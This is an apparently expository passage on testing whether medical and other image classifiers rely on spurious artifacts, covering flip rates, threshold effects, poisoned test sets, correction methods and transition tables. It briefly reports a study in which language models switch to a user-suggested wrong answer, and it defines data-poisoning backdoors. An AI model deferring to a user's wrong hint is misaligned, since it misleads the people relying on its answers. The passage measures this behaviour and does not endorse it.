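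The net change in accuracy can hide many flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied flips between two models given the same image, rather than one model given two copies of an image. Two ResNet-152 image classifiers, trained with different random starting values but otherwise identical, both had an accuracy of 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. In the frame experiment of Mikołajczyk and colleagues, flips went in opposite directions partly because the frames varied. Thin frames usually moved predictions from malignant to benign, and large ones did the opposite. The number of "malignant" answers rose by 80, although 128 answers changed.

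*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of language models that revise their answers, splits flips into two rates with separate denominators. One is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the other is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. In the ten-lesion table they are 2/9 (22%) and 1/1 (100%). Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, because they refer to different groups. With *A* for the accuracy on clean copies, the correct combination is

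change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × (share of wrong answers repaired) − *A* × (share of correct answers spoiled).

For the ten lesions, this is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.22 = −0.10. A classifier with the same two rates but a clean accuracy of 80% would gain about 2 points of accuracy from the patch. A tester who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, even though the classifier's reliance on the patch would be no more acceptable.

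Yan and colleagues use another denominator that doesn't suit artifact tests. They divide the rate of harmful flips by the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate, the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This makes it easier to compare pairs of models with different error rates. For the ten lesions, with the clean copies in place of the old model, the result is 0.2/(0.9 × 0.2) = 1.11. If the patch had turned all ten answers into "benign", the result would be the same, 0.5/(0.9 × 0.5) = 1.11. The artifact also causes the errors in the denominator, so its effect cancels.

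### Distance from the threshold

A prediction flips only if the shift moves the output across the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a lesion whose logit falls from 12 to 5 doesn't flip, but one whose logit falls from 0.1 to −0.1 does. In the ten-lesion table, three lesions flip with a threshold of 0, only M4 flips with a threshold of 1.5, and none flip with a threshold of 2.5, although the shifts are the same in all three cases.

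In Nauta and colleagues' results, for example, painting out the patches raised the uncorrected model's probability of malignancy in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.268 on average. Only 21.1% crossed the threshold of 0.4, because most had started close to zero. Inserting patches into malignant images moved the corrected model's probability by only 0.206 on average, but 33.5% of those images flipped. Their probabilities clustered around the threshold, so smaller shifts were enough.

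The editing itself can also flip images near the threshold. To test this, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over random ellipses in images that had no patches. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 for the uncorrected model and from 0.868 to 0.793 for the corrected one. By the accuracy identity, at least 3% and 7% of the malignant images flipped, respectively, and more if some flipped from benign to malignant. Some of the ellipses covered part of a lesion, so these figures probably overstate the effect of painting on plain skin.

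A low flip rate can therefore mean that the model ignores the artifact, or that it is too confident for the artifact to change its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with and without an inserted sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. For questions that a model answered correctly without the sentence, they measured its lead, which is the logit of its own answer minus the logit of the named option, and the push, which is how much the sentence reduced that lead. The named option can become the answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

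Further training to turn the base models into assistants multiplied their typical leads by two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The assistants changed their answers less often than the base models did, although the sentence pushed them at least as much. Within each model, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead was several times larger for firmly held ones. Most of the difference in flip rates therefore came from the leads.

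The same could happen when developers correct an image classifier. If the correction raised M4's clean logit from 2 to 6 and the patch still lowered it by 4, M4 would no longer flip, although its reliance on the patch would be unchanged. Yao and colleagues address this by sorting the initially correct questions into five equal groups by lead and comparing models at the same lead. A tester could sort lesions by clean margin in the same way. This comparison assumes that the models' logits are on the same scale, so the tester may need to rescale them first.

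### Chest X-rays with increasing bias

Besides their experiment with ten levels of bias, Xing and colleagues ran one with three of those levels and a probability threshold of 0.5. The level of bias is the probability that an X-ray showing an effusion has the back-to-front view. They trained five classifiers per setting, tested each on patients it had not seen in training, and averaged the results.

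| Bias level | Predictions changed by editing the view | AUC, real images | AUC, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.0% | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| 0.75 | 25.3% | 0.816 | 0.663 |
| 0.95 | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |

Between the first two levels, the share of changed predictions more than tripled, while the AUC on real images fell by only 0.025. At the highest level, the AUC on edited images was close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The 59.3% figure is uncertain because its standard deviation across the five classifiers was 19.7 points. Comparing the two views on real images would not have revealed the problem, because the difference in AUC between them was nearly the same at the lowest level (0.081) and the highest (0.084).

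The published flip rate does not separate changes to a positive prediction from changes to a negative one, but the make-up of the data gives a good idea of which were more common. At the highest level, only about 14% of the images had the back-to-front view, so at least 45 of the 59 percentage points must have come from front-to-back images that the generator turned into back-to-front ones. Almost none of these patients had an effusion. If the classifier moved in the direction its training data favoured, most of the changed predictions were new false alarms.

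As a control, Xing and colleagues also mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours. The share of predictions that changed stayed flat as the bias grew, so the rise in the flip rate was not due to a general sensitivity to edits. The control did not use the image generator, so it can't be used to tell how much of the 7% flip rate at the lowest bias level came from unintended changes the generator made. The classifier may also have relied on the view at that level, since effusions were still more common in back-to-front images.

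They then tried to correct the classifiers by adding generated copies with the opposite view to the training data. At the highest level, this cut the share of changed predictions from 59.3% to 11.5%, while the AUC on real images went from 0.703 to 0.712. Duplicating images with rare combinations of view and diagnosis only reduced the share to 46.8%, and at the lowest level it raised the share from 7.0% to 21.4%. That increase may be partly an effect of the threshold. Effusions made up only 13% of the images at the lowest level, so few predictions would normally be near 0.5. Duplicating the rarer images gives the classifier more examples of effusion, which would raise its probabilities and move more of them close to 0.5, even if it did not rely more on the view.

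## Accuracy on test copies that all carry the artifact

Instead of comparing the two copies of each image, a tester can compare accuracy on the ordinary test set with accuracy on the poisoned one. The comparison has four steps:

1. Measure the uncorrected model's accuracy on the ordinary test set.
2. Insert the artifact into every test image, whatever its class, leave the labels unchanged, and measure the accuracy again.
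3. Apply the correction procedure to the model.
4. Measure the corrected model's accuracy on both versions of the test set.

If the uncorrected model relies on the artifact, its accuracy should fall between steps 1 and 2. A successful correction makes that fall smaller and keeps accuracy on the ordinary images close to what it was before. The fall can understate how many diagnoses the artifact changed, because those it changes from wrong to right offset those it changes from right to wrong.

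### From coloured digits to skin lesions

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained a network on data in which 20% of that digit's images had a distinctive colour and all other images were white. They then measured accuracy on a realistic test set, coloured in the same way as the training data, and on one in which every image had the colour. All the networks scored about 99% on the realistic set. On the fully coloured set, some lost little accuracy, but others fell to as low as 10% because they decided by the colour alone. The training setup was the same for all ten digits, so an artifact's frequency in the training data does not show how much a network will rely on it.

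Anders and colleagues then continued training with 20% of every digit's images coloured, so that the colour no longer predicted the digit. Afterwards the networks were almost as accurate on the fully coloured set as on the realistic one.

Some images in the realistic test set carry the artifact. In the digit experiment, this raised accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. In a collection of real photographs, the artifact may help the model far more often, and Anders and colleagues point out that a successful correction should then lower the measured accuracy. A small drop in accuracy on the ordinary test set in step 4 therefore does not prove that the correction harmed the model.

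They repeated the comparison on 100 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and called the test sets without and with the artifact 0% and 100% poisoned. They trained two copies of a network further in the same way, except that the corrected copy saw the artifact added to images of all classes. The other copy saw unmodified images, to show the effect of further training alone. A watermark from photographs of garbage trucks hardly affected either copy's accuracy. With the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, the uncorrected copy's accuracy collapsed on the poisoned set, while the corrected copy reached about 50%. But a photograph of a dog with a jigsaw pattern across it arguably does show a jigsaw puzzle, and the test only works if inserting the artifact leaves the right answer unchanged.

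*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) includes a control for its correction, which changed a chess-piece classifier's internal activity along a direction associated with watermarks. The correction raised accuracy on the poisoned test set by 31 points to 65% and lowered accuracy on the clean set by one point to 92%. Changes of the same strength along random directions left the poisoned accuracy unchanged in nine of ten trials, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network. The paper also reports 78% accuracy on the two test sets combined, but a model with no gap between the sets could have the same combined accuracy.

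In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues applied the protocol to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight classes. In one experiment they inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma training images, at random sizes, positions and angles. In another they used the band-aids already in the data. They poisoned the test set by inserting the text into every image, or by pasting in band-aids cut from randomly chosen photographs.

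They compared several correction methods that each retrained only the networks' last layers. One method, a-ClArC, estimates the direction in a hidden layer that separates images with the artifact from images without it. It then adds this direction to the activations of all images during further training, so that the direction no longer helps distinguish the classes. Another, RRR ("right for the right reasons"), penalises the network if its output is sensitive to the artifact's pixels. The uncorrected models had the same further training without either method.

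| Network | Model | Text: ordinary | Text: poisoned | Band-aid: ordinary | Band-aid: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Uncorrected | 86.9% | 19.1% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| VGG-16 | a-ClArC | 88.9% | 21.0% | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 85.4% | 32.4% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Uncorrected | 89.5% | 35.6% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 88.9% | 45.3% | 81.1% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 84.8% | 75.7% | 83.4% | 77.1% |
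| EfficientNet-B0 | Uncorrected | 90.8% | 30.2% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 87.3% | 79.4% | 84.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 89.8% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 80.1% |

The text lowered the uncorrected EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by about 61 points. After a-ClArC, it lowered accuracy by 8 points, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 3.5 points. The same method did almost nothing for VGG-16, and Pahde and colleagues suspect that the text was too strong a signal in this network for retraining the last layers to overcome.

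VGG-16's accuracy fell by 8.6 points when every test image carried a band-aid and by 67.8 points when every image carried the text. The two artifacts belong to classes of very different sizes, so these drops don't show that VGG-16 relied on the text eight times as much.

### Accuracy on the attacked class

Let *s* be the attacked class's share of the test set. Total accuracy on the poisoned test set is then

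total accuracy = *s* × (accuracy on the attacked class) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy on the other classes).

A model that relies completely on the artifact assigns every poisoned image to the attacked class. It gets all images of that class right and all others wrong, so its total accuracy is exactly *s*. The next table gives figures on the poisoned test set for three invented models, each 90% accurate on every class when the artifact is absent.

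| Model | Attacked class | Other classes | Total if *s* = 10% | Total if *s* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the artifact | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Relies on it partly | 100% | 40% | 46% | 70% |
| Relies on it completely | 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The completely reliant model behaves identically on both test sets but scores 10% on one and 50% on the other. With *s* = 50%, a model that misclassifies every input from the other classes still looks mediocre. Accuracy on the attacked class is an even worse measure. It rises from 90% to 100% when the model starts to rely on the artifact, and it does not distinguish partial from complete reliance.

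In ISIC 2019, about 18% of the images are melanomas, the attacked class for the text, so complete reliance on the text would leave an accuracy of about 18%. VGG-16's accuracy on images with text is 19.1%. About 51% of the images are ordinary moles, the class in which the band-aids occur, so complete reliance on the band-aids would leave an accuracy of about 51%. With band-aids, accuracy falls from 80.1% to 71.5%, which is roughly 29% of the fall that complete reliance would produce. With text, the corresponding figure is about 98%. The difference between the two artifacts is still large, but much smaller than the raw falls suggest.

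The useful figures are the model's accuracy on inputs from the other classes and the proportion of those inputs that it assigns to the attacked class. With two classes, these always add up to 100%, so either is enough. In the ten-lesion table, the patch raises accuracy on the attacked class (benign) from 80% to 100%. Accuracy on malignant lesions falls from 100% to 60%, and the proportion of them classified as benign rises from zero to 40%.

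With more classes, the two figures can lead to different conclusions. All ten digit networks of Anders and colleagues lost some accuracy on the fully coloured set, including the one trained with coloured 2s, whose mistakes did not concentrate on the digit 2. That network probably made mistakes because coloured digits were unfamiliar, not because it had learned the colour as a sign of a 2. These mistakes would lower accuracy on the other classes, but the proportion assigned to the attacked class would stay low. A tester should also compare that proportion with its value on the clean copies, since every classifier wrongly assigns some images to the attacked class even without the artifact.

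*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, by Pahde and colleagues, uses "attacked class" in the sense used here. It reports that class's false positive rate rather than accuracy on it. The false positive rate is the proportion of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacked class. *Navigating Neural Space*, by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), instead applies "attacked" to single images with an inserted artifact.

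The definition also becomes ambiguous for a backdoor, an artifact that somebody plants together with false labels. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) inserted a green box into a third of the training images of one kind of bird and relabelled those images as another kind, which trains the network to predict the second kind whenever the box is present. These images show one class but are labelled as the other, and the class that matters for the test is the one in the labels. Security researchers usually call it the target class, and use "attack success rate" for the proportion of images from other classes that the network assigns to it when the artifact is present.

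Anders and colleagues expect ordinary artifacts to have much less influence than backdoors, because they appear in training alongside genuine signs of the class. But VGG-16's result with the inserted text shows that an ordinary artifact's influence can be almost total.

### Four medical datasets

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the protocol to four medical datasets. Pahde and colleagues added an imitation microscope lens to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. In HyperKvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, they added a timestamp to 10% of the images showing disease. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they brightened 10% of the images with an enlarged heart. In PTB-XL, a set of ten-second heart recordings, they inserted constant noise into one second of one channel for half of the patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping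 chamber. The results below are for uncorrected ResNet-family networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | False positive rate, clean | False positive rate, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 87% | 28% | 2% | 85% |
| HyperKvasir | 97% | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| CheXpert | 81% | 42% | 9% | 73% |
| PTB-XL | 96% | 94% | 0% | 43% |

On PTB-XL, accuracy fell by only two points, although the noise made the model report hypertrophy in 43% of the recordings that didn't show it. If the model gave one diagnosis per recording, both figures could be right only if at least 86% of the recordings showed hypertrophy. The figures fit an accuracy averaged over 23 yes-or-no decisions, one for each condition in the dataset. Getting one of the 23 decisions wrong in 43% of recordings lowers that average by 0.43/23, or about 1.9 points.

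The corrected models show the same problem. Two of the correction methods brought PTB-XL accuracy on the poisoned set back to 96%, but the false positive rate was 9% with one and 2% with the other.

One of the methods, p-ClArC, finds the artifact's direction in a hidden layer and removes it from every image's activations at prediction time, without retraining the network. On the skin images, this raised VGG-16's accuracy on the poisoned set from 25% to 58% but lowered its accuracy on the clean set from 85% to 42%, so the corrected model did better with the imitation lens than without it. Pahde and colleagues attribute such losses to "collateral damage", in which removing the artifact's direction also removes medical information encoded in the same direction.

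A tester who looked only at the poisoned accuracy would count this as a 33-point improvement, and one who looked only at the drop from clean to poisoned accuracy would find that it had disappeared. Bareeva and colleagues proposed applying the correction only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the artifact in the image. With a conditional version of p-ClArC, VGG-16 scored 84% on the clean set and 59% on the poisoned one.

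### When accuracy recovers but the heatmap does not

*Reveal to Revise* also measures "artifact relevance", the percentage of a model's output score that a heatmap attributes to the artifact. The heatmap comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network's layers and divides it among the pixels.

For EfficientNet-B0 and the inserted text, a-ClArC raised poisoned accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, but artifact relevance also rose, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching its answer rather than penalising its use of the artifact.

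If the correct diagnosis had a larger lead over melanoma, the text would no longer change the prediction, even though it added as much to the melanoma logit as before. Poisoned accuracy would recover, while the heatmap would still show the text contributing to the melanoma score.

A more harmless possibility is that the text may now raise the logits of all classes by similar amounts. A heatmap of any one class's score would then show a large contribution from the text, even though it has no effect on the choice between classes. The poisoned accuracy and the heatmap cannot distinguish this explanation from the first one, but the paired shift in the margin can, because it stays large under the first explanation and is about zero under this one.

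The opposite result also occurs. RRR cut VGG-16's artifact relevance from 76.3% to 12.0%, but poisoned accuracy rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. Judged by the heatmap, the correction had removed most of the problem, but the network still misdiagnosed most images containing the text. RRR trains the network to be insensitive to the artifact's pixels, which is close to what the heatmap measures, so low artifact relevance is weak evidence that the correction worked. Anders and colleagues mention research showing that a network can be altered to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions.

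Poisoned accuracy is a better guide than the heatmap to whether the artifact still changes diagnoses. But the heatmap can be a useful warning that the artifact's pixels still contribute to the score.

### When the edit itself does damage

*Reveal to Revise* notes that a pasted artifact may cover clinical evidence, which also limits the comparison between the two test sets. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, the green box hides much of the bird's beak, a genuine feature for recognising the bird. Even a model that ignores green boxes may change its answer on such a picture.

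Adding the artifact can also change the rest of the image. One ImageNet artifact is a grey frame around photographs of mountain bikes. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adds it to other photographs by shrinking each picture to fit inside the frame. The two copies then differ in object size as well as in the frame, and either difference could cause a fall in accuracy. A third copy, shrunk the same way but with a plain border, would help separate the two effects.

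Testing the corrected model on the same images partly checks whether accuracy fell because the inserted text covered evidence. With a-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 diagnosed 79.4% of these images correctly, so the text must have left enough evidence visible in most of them. Covered evidence therefore explains little of the uncorrected model's fall to 30.2%.

The band-aid results are less clear. All the EfficientNet-B0 models, corrected or not, scored between 80.1% and 80.4% on the poisoned set, about five points below their ordinary accuracy. Either none of the corrections worked, or most of the drop came from covered lesions or badly cut band-aids rather than reliance. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues found similarly small drops that no correction reduced, and concluded that band-aids had little effect on those networks. They also call the automatic cutting and pasting error-prone.

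Anders and colleagues avoided covering any pixels by adding the artifact's estimated direction to the activations in a hidden layer instead of editing the image. But they had used the same direction to correct the model, so the test shows only that the model has become insensitive to that direction. If the estimate is poor, the model can pass and still rely on the real artifact. They suspect the estimate was poor for a coloured pattern in photographs of ocarinas (small wind instruments). The corrected model scored far better than the uncorrected one on the poisoned set, but its heatmaps still showed relevance on parts of the pattern.

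### Subtracting the error under a control edit

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build a control into the measure itself. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and ask them whether a particular object is present. A cue is a feature that can suggest the wrong answer, such as the surrounding scene or a sentence pasted onto the picture. To measure reliance on a cue, they make one edit in which it points to the wrong answer and a matching control edit in which it does not:

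*R* = Pr[*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*′] − Pr[*f*(*x*″) ≠ *y*″].

*x*′ is the input after the misleading edit, *x*″ is the input after the control edit, *y*′ and *y*″ are the correct answers, and *f* is the model. Each term is an error rate. In practice, Mohammad and Younis average the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer, so *R* can reflect changes too small to alter the model's answer.

For the scene cue, they erase an object and leave the things that usually accompany it. For example, they might erase the keyboard from a photograph of a desk but leave the monitor and mouse. The misleading question is whether there is a keyboard, and the control question is whether there is an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited photograph. If a model answers "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and to the second 5% of the time, its reliance is 0.35. Subtracting the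 second rate removes errors that come from a general tendency to answer "yes" or from damage the edit did to the whole picture. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

The control has to be interpreted differently when the cue is text, because the misleading sentence denies that the object is present and the control sentence confirms that it is. A model that relies on the text does worse with the misleading sentence and better with the control sentence than it would with no text. *R* measures the full difference between the two, so it is normally larger than the harm done by misleading text compared with no text.

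Mohammad and Younis then predict a model's error on new images as its error on ordinary questions plus, for each cue, its reliance on that cue multiplied by the proportion of new questions on which the cue misleads. The size of the attacked class matters in a poisoned test set for the same reason. The artifact misleads only on images from the other classes, so the proportion is 1 − *s*.

Reliance measured on 100 edited photographs predicted which models would be fooled by handwritten stickers on real objects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models not used in designing the score. On new images from two collections, where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by predicted error instead of ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error rate from 30.4% to 18.8%. Choosing this way did not help on a third collection, although the researchers had predicted it would.

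Reliance on one cue was a poor predictor of reliance on another. Among 18 models, the rank correlation between reliance on the scene and reliance on pasted text was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A model that passes a test with one artifact therefore still needs testing with others.

### Correcting for one artifact can affect others

In another experiment in *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct VGG-16 for skin markers, then added band-aids, then rulers. After each round they measured accuracy on the ordinary test set and on three poisoned sets, one for each artifact.

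| Corrected for | Skin marker set | Band-aid set | Ruler set | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin marker | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Correcting for skin markers slightly raised accuracy on the band-aid set and lowered it by 0.3 points on the ruler set. The test set is a tenth of the data, or about 2,500 images, so the drop is about eight images and probably not meaningful. Pahde and colleagues kept the earlier penalties in place during later rounds so that the network would not relearn an old artifact. They found no new reliance, but warn that it might appear if more of the network were retrained.

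In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out when correcting for one artifact makes another more harmful. The paper uses a simplified model in which the genuine evidence and each artifact cast a vote of fixed weight for one of two classes. An artifact that appeared mostly with melanomas votes "melanoma" when present and "benign" when absent. The model classifies an image correctly when the votes for its true class outweigh the votes against it. Training on edited images in which an artifact appears at random reduces that artifact's weight to zero.

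Suppose the weights are 2 for the lesion, 1.5 for a ruler (a sign of melanoma) and 3 for a coloured patch (a sign of benign). In one version of Alavi's model, these are roughly the weights of features that agree with the diagnosis 88%, 82% and 95% of the time in training. A melanoma photographed with both a ruler and a patch gets 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the model diagnoses it correctly. After a correction for rulers, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model calls the melanoma benign because the ruler no longer offsets the patch. On a test set poisoned with patches, accuracy would therefore fall even though the correction worked as intended.

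In general, if an image's votes add up to a positive margin *M* and an artifact with weight *w* points to the correct class, removing that artifact causes a mistake exactly when *M* is no larger than *w*. Yet accuracy on the worst-affected group never falls. Here that group is melanomas with a patch and no ruler, whose margin rises from 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5 to −1. The model gets them wrong both before and after, so a tester who watched only that group would miss the new mistakes in other groups.

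The order of the corrections matters too. If the developers had started with the patch, the lesion's weight of 2 would have exceeded the ruler's 1.5, and the model would have classified every combination correctly whenever the lesion showed the right signs. Alavi proves that correcting the artifacts with the largest weights first requires the fewest corrections.

In simulations that follow the assumptions closely, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the training images, the corrected artifacts kept some weight and only 35% occurred. Many real corrections are incomplete in this way, which may be one reason the effect is hard to see in the *Reveal to Revise* figures. Each poisoned set in that paper also had only one artifact added, so images in which a ruler and a patch pushed the prediction in opposite directions would have appeared only by chance. A tester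 could look for this effect directly by inserting both artifacts into the same images and measuring accuracy on each class before and after every correction.

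## Differences between classes and directions

In the ten-lesion table, the patch made the classifier worse on the malignant lesions and better on the benign ones. The next table splits the figures by true class.

| True class | Mean logit shift | Mean probability shift | Flips | Correct, clean copies | Correct, artifact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | −1.6 | −0.277 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 60% |
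| Benign | −0.8 | −0.137 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 100% |
| All ten | −1.2 | −0.207 | 3 of 10 | 90% | 80% |

The patch lowers sensitivity from 100% to 60% and raises specificity from 80% to 100%, because it lowers the melanoma logit in both classes. This shifts the output towards the wrong answer for a malignant lesion and towards the right answer for a benign one. The size of the shift can also differ between classes, because a neural network doesn't simply add the evidence from the patch to the evidence from the lesion.

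Pooling the two classes can cancel their effects, depending on which output is measured. The melanoma logit falls in both classes, so its pooled mean of −1.2 omits only the difference in size. The margin of the true class over the other class falls by 1.6 for malignant lesions but rises by 0.8 for benign ones, so the pooled mean is −0.4. If the patch had lowered every melanoma logit by the same amount, this pooled margin would not have changed.

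Accuracy has the same problem, and the mix of lesions makes it worse. If the two classes kept the rates in the table but only one lesion in ten was malignant, adding a patch to every image would raise accuracy from 82% to 96%, although the classifier would then miss 40% of the melanomas. With one malignant lesion for every two benign ones, accuracy would be 86.7% with or without the patches.

The gain on benign lesions also reflects reliance on patches. It comes entirely from the repairing flip of B5, which the classifier would still misclassify as a melanoma in any clinic that doesn't use patches.

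### Ink around moles

Surgical ink shifts a classifier's output in the opposite direction. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues drew the pen marks on the skin instead of editing the photographs. They also cropped the photographs by hand to show only the lesion.

| Photographs | Sensitivity (23 melanomas) | Specificity (107 moles) | AUC |
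|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The rise in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, and the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap widely. The fall in specificity amounts to 41 moles. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common around the melanomas in the classifier's training images, which would make melanoma the attacked class. They also used heatmaps to link the blue marks to the false alarms.

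The AUC fell by just 0.047 because it depends only on the order of the scores. Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most moles, even though many moles crossed the decision threshold.

The classifier performed better on the cropped photographs than on the unmarked originals, so cropping did more than remove ink. Using the cropped photographs as the baseline would make ink appear to lower specificity by 51 points, instead of the 38 measured against the unmarked originals.

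A test set containing only melanomas would have made the ink look harmless, or even slightly helpful. A later study, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, kept photographs with surgical marks, partly because its data had no benign lesions that the ink could lead the classifier to mislabel. But its classifier had to separate invasive melanomas, which have grown into deeper skin, from in situ melanomas, which have not. The study mentions a theoretical risk that the more suspicious lesions, such as thick melanomas, might be the ones outlined. In that case the classifier would treat ink as evidence of invasion and mislabel more in situ melanomas as invasive.

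### A table of clean and artifact predictions

A transition table counts how often each prediction on the clean copy went with each prediction on the artifact copy. It needs a separate block for each true class. For the ten lesions it looks like this:

| True class | Prediction on the clean copy | "Melanoma" on the artifact copy | "Benign" on the artifact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | "Melanoma" | 3 | 2 |
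| Malignant | "Benign" | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | "Melanoma" | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | "Benign" | 0 | 4 |

These counts show the direction of each flip, and a reader can use them to compute every flip rate, with any denominator, and the sensitivity and specificity on both copies. The row of zeros means that the classifier called no malignant lesion benign on its clean copy, so the test cannot show whether adding a patch ever makes the classifier detect a melanoma it had missed.

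Sensitivity and specificity do not determine the transition table. In Winkler and colleagues' figures, the classifier called 90 of the 107 moles benign without ink and 49 with it. If ink corrected none of the 17 original false alarms, 41 moles flipped. If it corrected all 17, 58 others must have flipped the opposite way, for a total of 75. The lower figure is more plausible because ink generally raised the scores, but only the transition table would show the actual number.

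The table grows quickly with the number of classes. The eight classes of ISIC 2019 need eight blocks of 64 cells, and a test set of 2,500 images would leave most of the 512 cells nearly empty. A more practical summary gives, for each true class, the number of predictions that stayed the same, moved into the attacked class, moved out of it, or moved between other classes.

### Artifacts that agree with the label or contradict it

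A tester can put the artifact only in images where it agrees with the label, or only in those where it contradicts the label, instead of in every image. In the patch example, the agreeing test set has patches on the benign lesions and none on the malignant ones, and the contradicting set is the reverse. Neither set requires running the model again, because the tester already has its output for both copies of every lesion.

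| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 100% | 80% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Patches agree with the label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Patches contradict the label | 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Patches on all lesions | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.88 |

The gap of 30 points between the agreeing and contradicting sets is larger than the 10 points between no patches and patches everywhere. With two classes there is an exact relation:

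accuracy (agreeing) − accuracy (contradicting) = (flips towards the attacked class − flips away from it) / *n*.

Adding a patch to every lesion corrects some predictions on benign lesions and causes errors on malignant ones, and these effects offset each other in overall accuracy. Comparing accuracy with patches only on benign lesions to accuracy with patches only on malignant lesions adds them instead, because both are shifts towards "benign".

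Palepu and Beam (2022) used an early form of this test in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They gave each of five chest diagnoses its own symbol and printed symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. Of the X-rays with symbols, 90% had the symbols for every diagnosis the patient had, and the other 10% had the symbols for every diagnosis the patient did not have.

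Palepu and Beam trained the same type of network either directly on the diagnoses or with CLIP, a method that matches images to text, here the radiologists' reports. They then trained all the networks further on a small set of X-rays without symbols and tested them on 234 others. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five diagnoses.

| Training method | Symbols in training | Original X-rays | Symbol on patients with the diagnosis | Symbol on patients without it |
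|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | No | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Diagnoses | Yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP | No | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means the network almost always ranked a patient without the diagnosis above one with it. On the original X-rays, the AUCs of the two networks trained with symbols differ by only 0.01, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. Most of the contrast comes from the contradicting placement. The agreeing placement alone is a weak test, because an AUC of 0.814 can rise by at most 0.186.

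CLIP's advantage depended heavily on the further training. Training on clean X-rays raised the AUC with contradicting symbols from 0.165 to 0.648 for the CLIP model, but only from 0.001 to 0.012 for the other network. The average also hides differences between diagnoses. For the CLIP model, the gap between the placements was 0.379 for pleural effusion and 0.159 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Each diagnosis had its own symbol, so either the symbol or the disease could explain this difference.

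The absence of an artifact can also cause errors. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to label images with a watermark as zebras and images without one as horses. It was always right when the watermark agreed with the label. Without watermarks, it labeled every image a horse and scored 50%. It got every zebra wrong because zebras, the attacked class, had lost the watermark they had in training. Putting the watermarks on horses instead of zebras should have reduced the same model's accuracy to 0%.

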